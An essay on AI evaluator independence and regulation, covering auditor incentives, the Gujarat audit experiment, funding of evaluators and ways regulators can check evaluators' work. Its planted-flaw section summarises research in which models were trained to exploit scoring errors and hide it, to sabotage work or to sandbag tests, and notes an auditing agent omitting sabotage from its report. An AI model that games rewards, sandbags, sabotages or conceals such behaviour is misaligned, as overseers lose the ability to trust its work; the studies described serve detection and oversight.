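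A developer can end up with a lenient evaluator without asking anyone to be lenient. In a hypothetical market with 100 developers, half the evaluators are strict and half are lenient. Strict evaluators report a serious problem in 60 percent of their evaluations, and lenient ones in 10 percent. At first, 50 developers have a strict evaluator. Each developer keeps its evaluator after a clean report and picks a new one at random after a bad report.

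In the first year, 30 of the 50 developers with strict evaluators get a bad report and switch, and 15 of them happen to land on a lenient one. Only 5 developers with lenient evaluators switch, and on average 2.5 of them land on a strict one. Lenient evaluators now have 62.5 percent of the market. After three years they have about 76 percent, and their share eventually settles at about 86 percent:

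(0.6 × 0.5) ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86

Nobody in this example has behaved improperly. Each developer may sincerely believe that the unfavorable report was wrong, or that the new evaluator is faster or friendlier. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the worst effect, which is on the strict evaluators themselves. They will notice why they are losing customers, and some will soften their reports while others go out of business.

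The same calculation applies to unpaid evaluators, because a developer can offer them early access to its next model or invite somebody else. Removing fees therefore solves only part of the problem if the developer still chooses the evaluator.

Officials would find it hard to punish a developer for switching evaluators, because many reasons for switching are innocent. They can at least require developers to disclose the switch. American securities rules require a listed company that changes its auditor to disclose the change promptly and describe any recent disagreements with the old auditor, which must then state whether it agrees with that account. Officials could apply a similar rule to AI developers at very little cost.

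### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

Regulators, auditors and factories all told the economists who studied the system that its audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 on average for an audit. At that price, many auditors presumably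 skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

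1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later.
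4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also visited some factories that were audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with actual conditions at the factories under both systems.

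#### What happened to the reports

Under the old rules, auditors mostly reported that factories were just inside the limit, which was 150 milligrams per cubic metre for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The table gives the share of readings between 75 and 100 percent of that limit, where an auditor might put a made-up number to avoid attention.

| Readings just under the dust limit | Old rules | New rules |
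|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Back-checks | 19 percent | 14 percent |

The auditors under the old rules reported that only 7 percent of readings broke the dust limit. The back-checks put it at 59 percent.

Across all pollutants, auditors working under the old rules reported about 84 percent of readings as within the limits, but back-checks at the same factories found only about 56 percent within them. Roughly 29 percent of the readings were therefore false reports of compliance. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, though the 39 percent in the table suggests that some false reporting continued.

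Some firms audited factories under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied. So even if the new scheme, which paid well, attracted better auditors, that doesn't explain the result. Bazerman and others had argued, in work the economists cite, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, at least, the auditors' reports changed a great deal when their incentives did, which is encouraging for anyone who worries about a shared outlook.

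#### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how spread out the readings are). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to about 0.11 standard deviations.

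The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The factories that cleaned up were the worst polluters, and Duflo and colleagues think this is because only they had much to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

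This matters for AI legislators because an unfavourable audit has no automatic consequence under the Illinois law. A developer there may therefore respond to an honest auditor much as the moderately dirty factories did.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the economists' report to their funder, describes a simpler remedy they also tried. They hired recently retired staff of the regulator to inspect some factories more often, which raised the average from two visits a year to four. The extra visits led to more citations, but in the preliminary analysis they did not significantly reduce pollution. So a regulator that does more of its own inspections won't necessarily do better than one that reforms the market for private audits.

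#### Which part did the work?

The experiment can't answer this, because every factory under the new rules got the whole package. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the parts would do much alone:

- Higher pay without back-checks would let an auditor pocket the money and write the same false report.
- If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable, and back-checks would do little to change that.
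- An auditor whom the researchers assigned at random, but who had to accept the old price, still couldn't afford to take the measurements.

There is weaker evidence on two of the parts. When accuracy pay began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to reports under the old rules. Nothing else obvious changed then, but the researchers did not randomise the timing, so a less obvious change might explain the rise. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after a back-check at one of their other factories, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

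Copying only one part of the package is therefore risky for a regulator. A state that pays AI evaluators from a central fund but lets developers choose them can't claim that the Gujarat experiment supports its policy.

The regulator adopted most of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the study, the board's leaders in 2012 approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and put them into effect in January 2015. 3ie does not list accuracy pay among the changes.

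#### How far this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results from dye and textile factories may not apply to other sectors, and frontier AI is harder to check. A second team can back-check a factory audit by measuring the dust from the same chimney ten days later, and can expect a similar number. Many AI evaluations have no agreed true value, so an accuracy bonus would reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever did the back-check.

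The Gujarat experiment also drew on more than 30 audit firms each year. A regulator that wants an evaluation of biological risks may find only two qualified groups, too few for random assignment to make much difference. New evaluators also need time to understand a developer's systems. The economists suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complicated fields such as financial auditing, and AI is surely another such field.

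The reform was probably worth its cost. The economists estimate that it cost about $1,300 per factory and brought about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They followed the reform for only two years, and they note that the back-checkers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### Credit ratings and Arthur Andersen

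People who worry about AI evaluators often bring up two failures in American finance. The first came before the crash of 2008, when banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Keller Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. Many bundles with the highest rating were far less safe than the rating implied.

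Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support at least part of this story. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one credit rating agency and found that the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business. The gap between the two teams' judgments also predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of a company differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

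Both findings are what we would expect if payment biased the ratings. But neither study was a randomised experiment, and the agencies could have got some ratings wrong simply because they misjudged the housing market. The research provides much stronger support for the claim that issuers' money affected ratings than for the claim that it caused the crash.

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. That is plausible, but we can't learn from one case how often consulting fees corrupt audits, or whether Andersen would have done better if Enron had paid it only for the audit.

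Andersen's other clients abandoned it because of its failure. Reputation can therefore discipline an auditor, but in this case it did so only after Enron's employees had lost their jobs and pensions. Scholl adds that governments have since been reluctant to let another large accounting firm fail, and that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000.

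The reforms after these scandals mostly did not change who chose the auditor. Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to their clients and created a body to oversee them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to payment upfront, so they lost less money by giving an answer the issuer disliked, but the issuer still picked the agency. When Duflo and colleagues published their study in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

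### Who pays AI evaluators now

METR has gone furthest in refusing money. It doesn't accept compensation for assessing risks, and it counts its investigation of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as a risk assessment, so OpenAI did not pay for that work. METR also turns down donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its funding comes from foundation and individual gifts, some money from UK AISI, and a small contract to advise the European AI Office.

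METR uses free computing from developers for its own research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so a developer could show displeasure by withdrawing that support. METR also competes with developers for staff. Its leader, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that assessing developers' increasingly complicated safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for the developers. A donor-funded nonprofit will struggle to match what those companies pay.

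Refusing fees has not removed the pressure either. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers will want to keep working with them. This pressure can lead auditors to leave out unflattering claims, as METR did in its report on four companies.

Other evaluators think it is fine to take fees. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as they are in larger and older industries. This is reasonable, since auditors in other industries expect the audited company to pay, and a field that depends on donors may stay too small to evaluate everything governments want evaluated. But when evaluators take fees, officials have to look harder at the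 terms.

Epoch AI's *Our Funding* discloses the research group's paid work, including model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for a new benchmark for Anthropic in 2024. A reader of an Epoch comparison of two companies' models can at least check whether either company has been a customer.

### What the AI Evaluator Forum asks for

On 18 September 2026, less than a week after several developers had promised to let evaluators in, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and people from METR, SecureBio and Transluce, all in a personal capacity. They set out five conditions for a credible embedded evaluation:

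- A developer may not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
- The developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Redaction is time-limited and only for specified reasons.
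- Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues even if their conclusions are unflattering.
- Evaluators get the same access as the developer's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees, except for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

Current practice falls well short of these conditions, given the limits on Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff and on SecureBio's right to publish. Goodfire would also fail the independence condition if OpenAI pays it a significant amount for helping with training.

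The letter is weakest on who chooses the evaluators. The signatories want developers to embed several, which helps because dropping one of four is more noticeable than replacing the only one. But the developer still picks all of them and may pay them a fixed fee. The condition on retaliation comes closest to addressing this. However, a developer can't convincingly promise to keep funding a group that has just embarrassed it, so the money would probably have to come from somewhere else.

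The permitted reasons for redaction are also broad. They include "critical interests in intellectual property", which could cover much of what Anthropic removed from METR's November report. Some of the signatories' organisations stand to gain access and influence if developers accept the letter, which is a reason to read its demands critically, though most of them would be familiar to a financial auditor.

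### Comparing the remedies

None of the available remedies deals with every source of bias.

| Remedy | What it reduces most | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The state assigns evaluators | Hope of repeat work; shopping for lenient evaluators | Political pressure; dependence on the developer's cooperation |
| Levy or pooled fund | Direct fees and, if the fund also chooses, shopping | Influence over the fund itself |
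| Philanthropy | Fees from developers | Dependence on access and on a few donors |
| Insurers choose or require evaluators | Shopping, if a bad evaluation would cost the insurer money | Losses too large or unusual to insure |
| Cooling-off periods | Job-seeking and loyalty to a former employer | Fees, repeat work and access |

#### State assignment

Having the state assign evaluators is closest to what worked in Gujarat, and California's November report recommends that the state consider it. Evaluators would not need to please a developer to get their next job, because the state would assign it.

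The evaluator would then have a reason to please the state. Officials who had publicly attacked a company might assign it a harsh evaluator, and officials who wanted a local company to succeed might assign it a lenient one. The simplest protection is a lottery among qualified evaluators who have no conflict of interest. The state would also have to set the fee, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and give the evaluator a legal right to the models and records it needs. Without that right, a developer could give quick access to evaluators it liked and make the rest wait.

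#### A levy or pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers each pay about 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. When they wrote in July 2025, this was roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period so that none became too attached to one company.

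Because the fund would choose evaluators as well as pay them, it would also stop developers from shopping around for a favorable one. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, to set up the fund and provide its first money. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes its evaluations can threaten to leave. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. California's proposed surcharge on audit fees would be compulsory, but the money would go to public computing, so it wouldn't make evaluators more independent.

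#### Philanthropy

Donations pay for much of METR's work and keep developers' money out of it, but they are unpredictable. According to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz has supplied roughly 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding for AI safety research since 2017, and the collapse of FTX in 2022 ended about $32 million a year in grants. These figures cover safety research in general, so Moskovitz's share of evaluators' funding could be higher or lower.

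A dominant donor can create the shared outlook that independent evaluators are supposed to avoid. If several groups know that the same foundation will decide their next grants, they may avoid conclusions that its staff would find silly. Developers are also becoming donors. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits. That may do a lot of good, but an evaluator that accepted such a fellow would have to disclose it.

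#### Insurers

Koivula and Tlaie's model for AI is the German TÜV system, which began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An inspector who works for the insurer has good reason to be strict, because the insurer pays if the boiler explodes.

Insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that pass a credible evaluation. This should work best for frequent, moderate losses, such as when an agent deletes a customer's files. It works badly for catastrophes. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and a disaster does $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1 percent of the loss and has little reason to pay for an evaluation that would prevent the rest. Koivula and Tlaie accept that the scale of AI risks makes insurance difficult and want liability laws that make developers clearly responsible for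 harm.

#### Cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, and standard terms of engagement so that developers can't seek out friendlier ones. A ban of a year or two would stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of an immediate job offer, but it would also keep some of the most knowledgeable people out of a very small field. A sensible compromise would let former employees evaluate other companies' models immediately, but their old employer's only after a waiting period. They would also have to sell their shares in that employer or stay off its evaluations for as long as they hold them.

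The best combination is probably state assignment of evaluators by lottery, a compulsory levy to pay for it, and back-checks on the results. This is the closest option to the package that worked in Gujarat, and the other remedies can be added to it. Disclosure of fees, shares and past employment doesn't require many evaluators, so it is worth requiring even before a state has enough qualified evaluators for a lottery.

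### Licensed private regulators

A more ambitious idea is to let private organisations do much of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins who helped write California's November report, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described one version in 2023. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, has promoted another. In Fathom's version, as Scholl summarises it, the government sets standards for outcomes, such as how much risk is acceptable, and licenses IVOs. A developer that chooses to have an IVO certify it gets partial protection from lawsuits. If an IVO fails to deliver the outcomes, the government can take away its licence. Hadfield and Clark would also let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties on developers.

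The argument for this is that legislators decide how safe is safe enough and specialists work out how to measure it, so the state does not need to hire hundreds of experts on government salaries. IVOs compete for customers, so they have a reason to invent better and cheaper tests. Freedman hopes this division of labour would also protect the technical facts from political fights.

Scholl thinks competition would reward leniency. A developer wants an IVO that is quick, cheap and undemanding, so an IVO that insists on more than the legal minimum will lose business to one that doesn't. He expects the threat of losing a licence to do little to prevent this, because the rating agencies were lenient despite having official certification. The penalties for a bad rating came years later and were never big enough to threaten an agency's survival, while an agency that refused to be lenient would have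 lost market share immediately.

In some markets, customers would push for strict evaluators. Someone who buys a building, for example, wants it to meet the fire code. But Scholl doubts that AI buyers will demand strict IVOs, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A company that buys an AI agent might even see light certification as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

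Scholl also argues that fixing this with random assignment would remove the competition that was supposed to improve the tests, because developers who can't choose their IVO can't reward a good one. He also doubts that politics can be kept out, pointing out that vaccines are safe but this hasn't protected them from politics.

His argument about leniency is strong and fits the arithmetic of switching. The dilemma is less convincing, because IVOs that are randomly assigned can still compete for the state's favour, even though they no longer compete for the developers'. In Gujarat, auditors who could not choose their customers still earned up to 50 percent more if their readings were accurate. A state could plant flaws in test models, see which IVOs find them, and give those IVOs more work or higher fees. This would be harder than checking dust from a chimney, but an IVO that found a cheaper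 way to catch dangerous flaws would still profit from it.

Defenders of private regulators can also appeal to reputation. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence in related work that even Gujarat's auditors could charge more if they were known for accuracy. But they don't think reputation is enough, because American experience suggests that markets with a few well-known firms still need oversight.

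California has moved away from the version that worries Scholl most, because an IVO there can't sell developers protection from lawsuits. Hadfield now wants the state to consider assigning evaluations. Freedman signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which rules out fees that depend on the findings but lets the developer choose the evaluator.

The threat to revoke a licence still needs to be credible before a disaster happens. If the state learns that an IVO was lenient only after a catastrophe, the IVO may already have profited for years, as the rating agencies did. Regular back-checks could expose a lenient IVO within months, but to revoke its licence the state also needs other IVOs ready to take over its customers.

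## How can a regulator check an evaluator without repeating the work?

A regulator that can't repeat a whole evaluation can often repeat a small part of it. In Gujarat, rechecking a fifth of the readings was part of a package of changes that made auditors far more honest. A regulator could recheck AI evaluators' work too, and add several other checks that require more patience than technical skill from the official who orders them.

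### Back-checking a random sample

Suppose an evaluator's report rests on several hundred items, each of which is one task the model attempted and the score the evaluator gave it. The evaluator has shaded 10 percent of the items, meaning that it recorded them as safer than the evidence supports. An official draws some item numbers at random and asks a government institute such as CAISI to check them. Each draw has a 90 percent chance of landing on an honest item, so:

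P(at least one shaded item in n draws) = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

If 10 percent of the items in a report are shaded, checking 22 at random gives about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The length of the report hardly matters. The chance is 90 percent for a report with 10,000 items and 93 percent for one with 100. The share of shaded items matters much more.

| Share of items shaded | Items to check for a 90 percent chance of finding one |
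|---|---|
| 20 percent | 11 |
| 10 percent | 22 |
| 5 percent | 45 |
| 1 percent | 230 |

An evaluator may be able to mislead people by skewing just one result. If a single result out of 200 determines whether a model counts as dangerous, a random sample of 22 has only an 11 percent chance of including it. The official should therefore have the institute check every result that the conclusion depends on, and a random sample of the rest.

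Rescoring the recorded transcript takes the least work of any way to check an item. It also keeps random variation in the model's answers from affecting the comparison, since both scores are for the same answer. But an evaluator could have altered the transcript or left others out, so the institute should also rerun a few items on the model.

Honest evaluators will sometimes fail a back-check because people disagree about scores. If the institute disagrees with 2 percent of honest scores, an honest evaluator has a 36 percent chance of at least one mismatch in 22 items. Revoking licences after a single mismatch would soon leave the regulator without evaluators. Requiring two mismatches cuts the chance of a false accusation to 7 percent and still catches an evaluator that dishonestly adjusts its scores on a tenth of items about three times in four.

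One mismatch is a good reason to check more items. UK AISI designed its own testing this way, so that concerning or surprising results in quick automated tests trigger slower, more thorough ones. UK AISI also said it was an open question how often the quick tests miss something the thorough ones would find.

### Making shading unprofitable

Back-checks can deter shading even if they catch only some of it. An evaluator that weighs the costs will find that shading doesn't pay when:

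chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from shading

If a lenient report would bring an evaluator $1 million of future business, and the evaluator would lose a licence worth $5 million if caught, the chance of detection has to be above 20 percent for leniency to lose money on average.

A regulator can check an evaluator with little work. If an evaluator shades 10 percent of the items in a report, checking three at random has a 27 percent chance of catching it. A regulator that mainly wants to deter shading should therefore check a few items in every report. Checking 22 items in one report out of five would take more work, 22 checks for every five reports instead of 15, and would catch a given shaded report only 18 percent of the time.

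Detection deters shading only if penalties follow. If the regulator catches 90 percent of shaders but revokes the licences of only one in five of those it catches, a shader's chance of losing its licence is 18 percent, and shading is worth the risk again. Financial auditing shows how quickly enforcement can change. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, imposed $17.6 million in penalties on auditors in 2025. According to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, over 98 percent of that came before the board's chair left in July. The board finalised 28 auditing cases that year before the chair left and five under the acting chair.

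The calculation also assumes that evaluators know when they are shading their findings. Someone who drops an awkward sentence from a report to keep a developer friendly may not think of it as cheating, and so wouldn't weigh it against the value of a licence.

### A blind second evaluator

A regulator can ask a second evaluator to examine the same model without seeing the first evaluator's report, so that the second can't copy it. The regulator should receive both reports directly and release neither until both are in. The developer also has to not discuss the first evaluation, which is hard to enforce in a field where most people know each other.

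Two blind searches can also give an official a rough idea of how much both evaluators missed. Ecologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way. Suppose evaluator A finds 12 flaws in a model's safeguards, evaluator B finds 10, and 6 of the flaws are on both lists. B found half of A's flaws, so B probably finds about half of all the flaws there are:

estimated total = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different flaws, so about four remain. The official only has to count, though someone with technical knowledge must decide which flaws are the same. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone, because the lists will then overlap more than they would by chance.

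Full second evaluations are expensive, so the regulator should save them for the claims that matter most, plus a few others it chooses at random. The first evaluator shouldn't know which of its reports will get one.

### Test plans lodged in advance

An evaluator that chooses how to score a test after seeing the results can persuade itself that the scoring method with the most convenient result is the right one. METR published all three of its very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a less open evaluator could have published only one.

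Suppose a dangerous model has a 30 percent chance of looking safe under any one reasonable method of scoring. An evaluator that tries five methods and reports the most reassuring could make the model look safe up to 83 percent of the time:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

That assumes the five methods give independent answers. The figure would be lower if they tend to agree, but still above 30 percent.

The evaluator should file a plan with the regulator before testing begins. The plan should name the claim, the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, and say which results would count as dangerous. UK AISI set itself a similar goal of defining in advance which results would put a model above a danger threshold. Once the plan is filed, anyone can compare it with the evaluator's report to see whether the evaluator dropped a test or changed a rule.

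Medicine has been registering outcomes in advance for longer. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Only 2 of the 25 later trials did, and by then researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand. Medical research also changed in other ways over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

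A plan can't cover everything, since the best testers of safeguards improvise. Testers should be free to depart from the plan as long as they report where they did. The regulator should also keep the plan from the developer until testing is over, or the developer could prepare the model for the tests.

### Planted flaws

In a planted-flaw test, someone trains a hidden defect into a model, and evaluators try to find it without knowing what it is. This compares their work with a known answer, whereas the earlier checks compare it with the evaluator's own records or somebody else's judgement.

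Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scores its answers during training. For example, the model learned to associate chocolate with higher scores, so it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing. Four teams then had up to three days to work out what was wrong with it.

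Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only use the model through an interface, as a customer would, and did not find it. This suggests access matters, though one team's failure could be due to bad luck or a lack of skill. The training data also included documents describing the scoring errors, so the three successful teams could search for them. The training data of a model with a real hidden objective is unlikely to include such documents.

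Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs on its own models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless models and ran a lighter version of the usual audit. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent on its own flagged only one of the three saboteurs.

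Evaluators do much worse when a flaw is well hidden. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team led by researchers at UK AISI trained two models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly, on certain tests. They added three harmless models with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The evaluators classified only one of the five correctly, because they missed one sandbagger and mistook all three harmless models for sandbaggers. When also allowed to train the models, they got two right. Training on a single correct answer brought out the sandbaggers' full ability, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too.

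Those false accusations show why a planted-flaw test must include clean models. Otherwise, an evaluator could get full marks by condemning everything.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of models with planted flaws, includes no models without flaws, so it can't measure false alarms. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. An automated investigator could chat with each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With no extra tools, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many different prompts, raised this to 58 percent.

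The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, the investigator's average success rate was 51 percent on the easiest kind of model and 22 percent on the hardest. Tools that look inside a model did worse overall than the best prompting tools, which seems to conflict with the result from Marks and colleagues. But the investigator was a fairly small AI model that often used its tools badly, so human experts might get better results with them.

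#### Does finding planted flaws predict finding real ones?

Nobody knows yet how a regulator can check an evaluator without repeating the work. To find out, researchers would have to compare evaluators' scores on planted flaws with their success at finding real ones, but nobody has a complete list of the real flaws in any frontier model.

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it in ways researchers can often interpret, while a flaw that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. The evaluators also know they are being tested, so they keep looking after they would have stopped in a real evaluation.

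But some planted flaws may be harder to detect than those that arise on their own. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might. A model that sandbagged without such training might reveal it in its written reasoning, where an evaluator could catch it.

A planted-flaw test is therefore better at exposing weak evaluators than at certifying strong ones. An evaluator that can't find an unconcealed saboteur probably shouldn't be assessing sabotage, but finding one shows only minimal competence. The result is even weaker evidence when the test includes only a few flaws. An evaluator that finds three out of three could, at 95 percent confidence, have a true success rate as low as 37 percent. It would have to find 29 in a row to show that its rate is at least 90 percent.

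A regulator would also need new flaws for each round. Taylor and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models publicly, so evaluators can practise on them. Both groups started mainly from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model well behind the frontier. For a realistic exam, a developer would probably need to supply a newer model and a government institute would need to plant the flaw.

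### Reading the working papers

Treutlein and colleagues found that Anthropic's automated agent failed to flag two of the saboteurs even though the summaries of individual transcripts in its records had almost always described the sabotage. The agent left this out when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. The human researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

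An official could do some of this checking without understanding how a language model works, though an expert would spot more. The official could ask for the 20 transcripts that the evaluator's own software scored as most concerning, then ask the evaluator to explain each one. They could also count the tests in the logs and compare the total with the number in the report, or compare the report's first draft with the final version and ask who requested each change.

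The PCAOB checks audit firms without repeating their audits. Every year it inspects the American firms with the most listed clients, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors review selected parts of some of a firm's audits. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* explains that they choose most of these audits because they look risky, and a few at random.

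The most serious published finding is a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still be correct. Criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. If it doesn't, the PCAOB publishes the criticisms, as it did in September with parts of two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026).

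*PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest rates, based on 143 firms and parts of 780 audits.

| Type of firm | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38 percent | 23 percent |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20 percent | 8 percent |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | 52 percent | 18 percent |
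| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every three years or so | 53 percent | 32 percent |
| Foreign firms in the global networks | 24 percent | 26 percent |
| Other foreign firms | 76 percent | 58 percent |

These are high rates for a profession with licences, detailed standards and more than a century of practice. The rate is even higher for audits of brokerage firms, where inspectors faulted 66 percent of the audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). A first round of inspections of AI evaluators would probably also find many faults, and a regulator should expect this.

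#### Better auditors or a softer inspector?

The drop in the Big Four's rate from 20 to 8 percent may be too good to be true. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the rate would have been 14 to 17 percent if the earlier trend had continued, and puts the odds that chance alone produced the drop at 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff.

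Audit firms have 30 days to challenge a draft of their inspection report, and the board can then remove findings. The article's suggestion that the board did so is, by its own account, speculation. It is based partly on the reports' dates, which were the same for all four reports last year but spread across nine weeks this year.

The rates also fell at small American firms with little political influence, so favours to the Big Four can't fully explain the fall. But Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that audit regulators around the world again found problems in slightly more of the listed-company audits they inspected, so the American fall isn't part of a worldwide improvement. The PCAOB says it is still working out what caused it.

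Outsiders can't settle the question, because American law keeps the drafts and the firms' challenges secret. An inspector of AI evaluators could avoid this problem by publishing how many findings it dropped after a challenge, even if it kept the details confidential. It should also report results for randomly chosen evaluations separately. Inspectors find more problems per visit when they mostly choose risky audits, so the overall rate can change just because they chose differently.

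#### An inspector for AI evaluators

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say over its standards, which should give the body authority without making it as slow as a government agency. They also want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for published research on the quality of audits. That research could start without a new law, but researchers paid by developers to judge the developers' own evaluators have a conflict of interest.

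The PCAOB inspected about 64 audits at each of the Big Four, but an AI evaluator might finish only four major evaluations in a year, so an inspector could probably look at every one. A deficiency rate would mean very little with so few evaluations, since a single bad one would make it 25 percent. The inspector should therefore publish what it found in each evaluation.

The PCAOB's troubles also show why it matters who controls the inspector. A state that relies on an AI equivalent would need to protect that body's budget and board from developers and from politicians who want a favourable answer.

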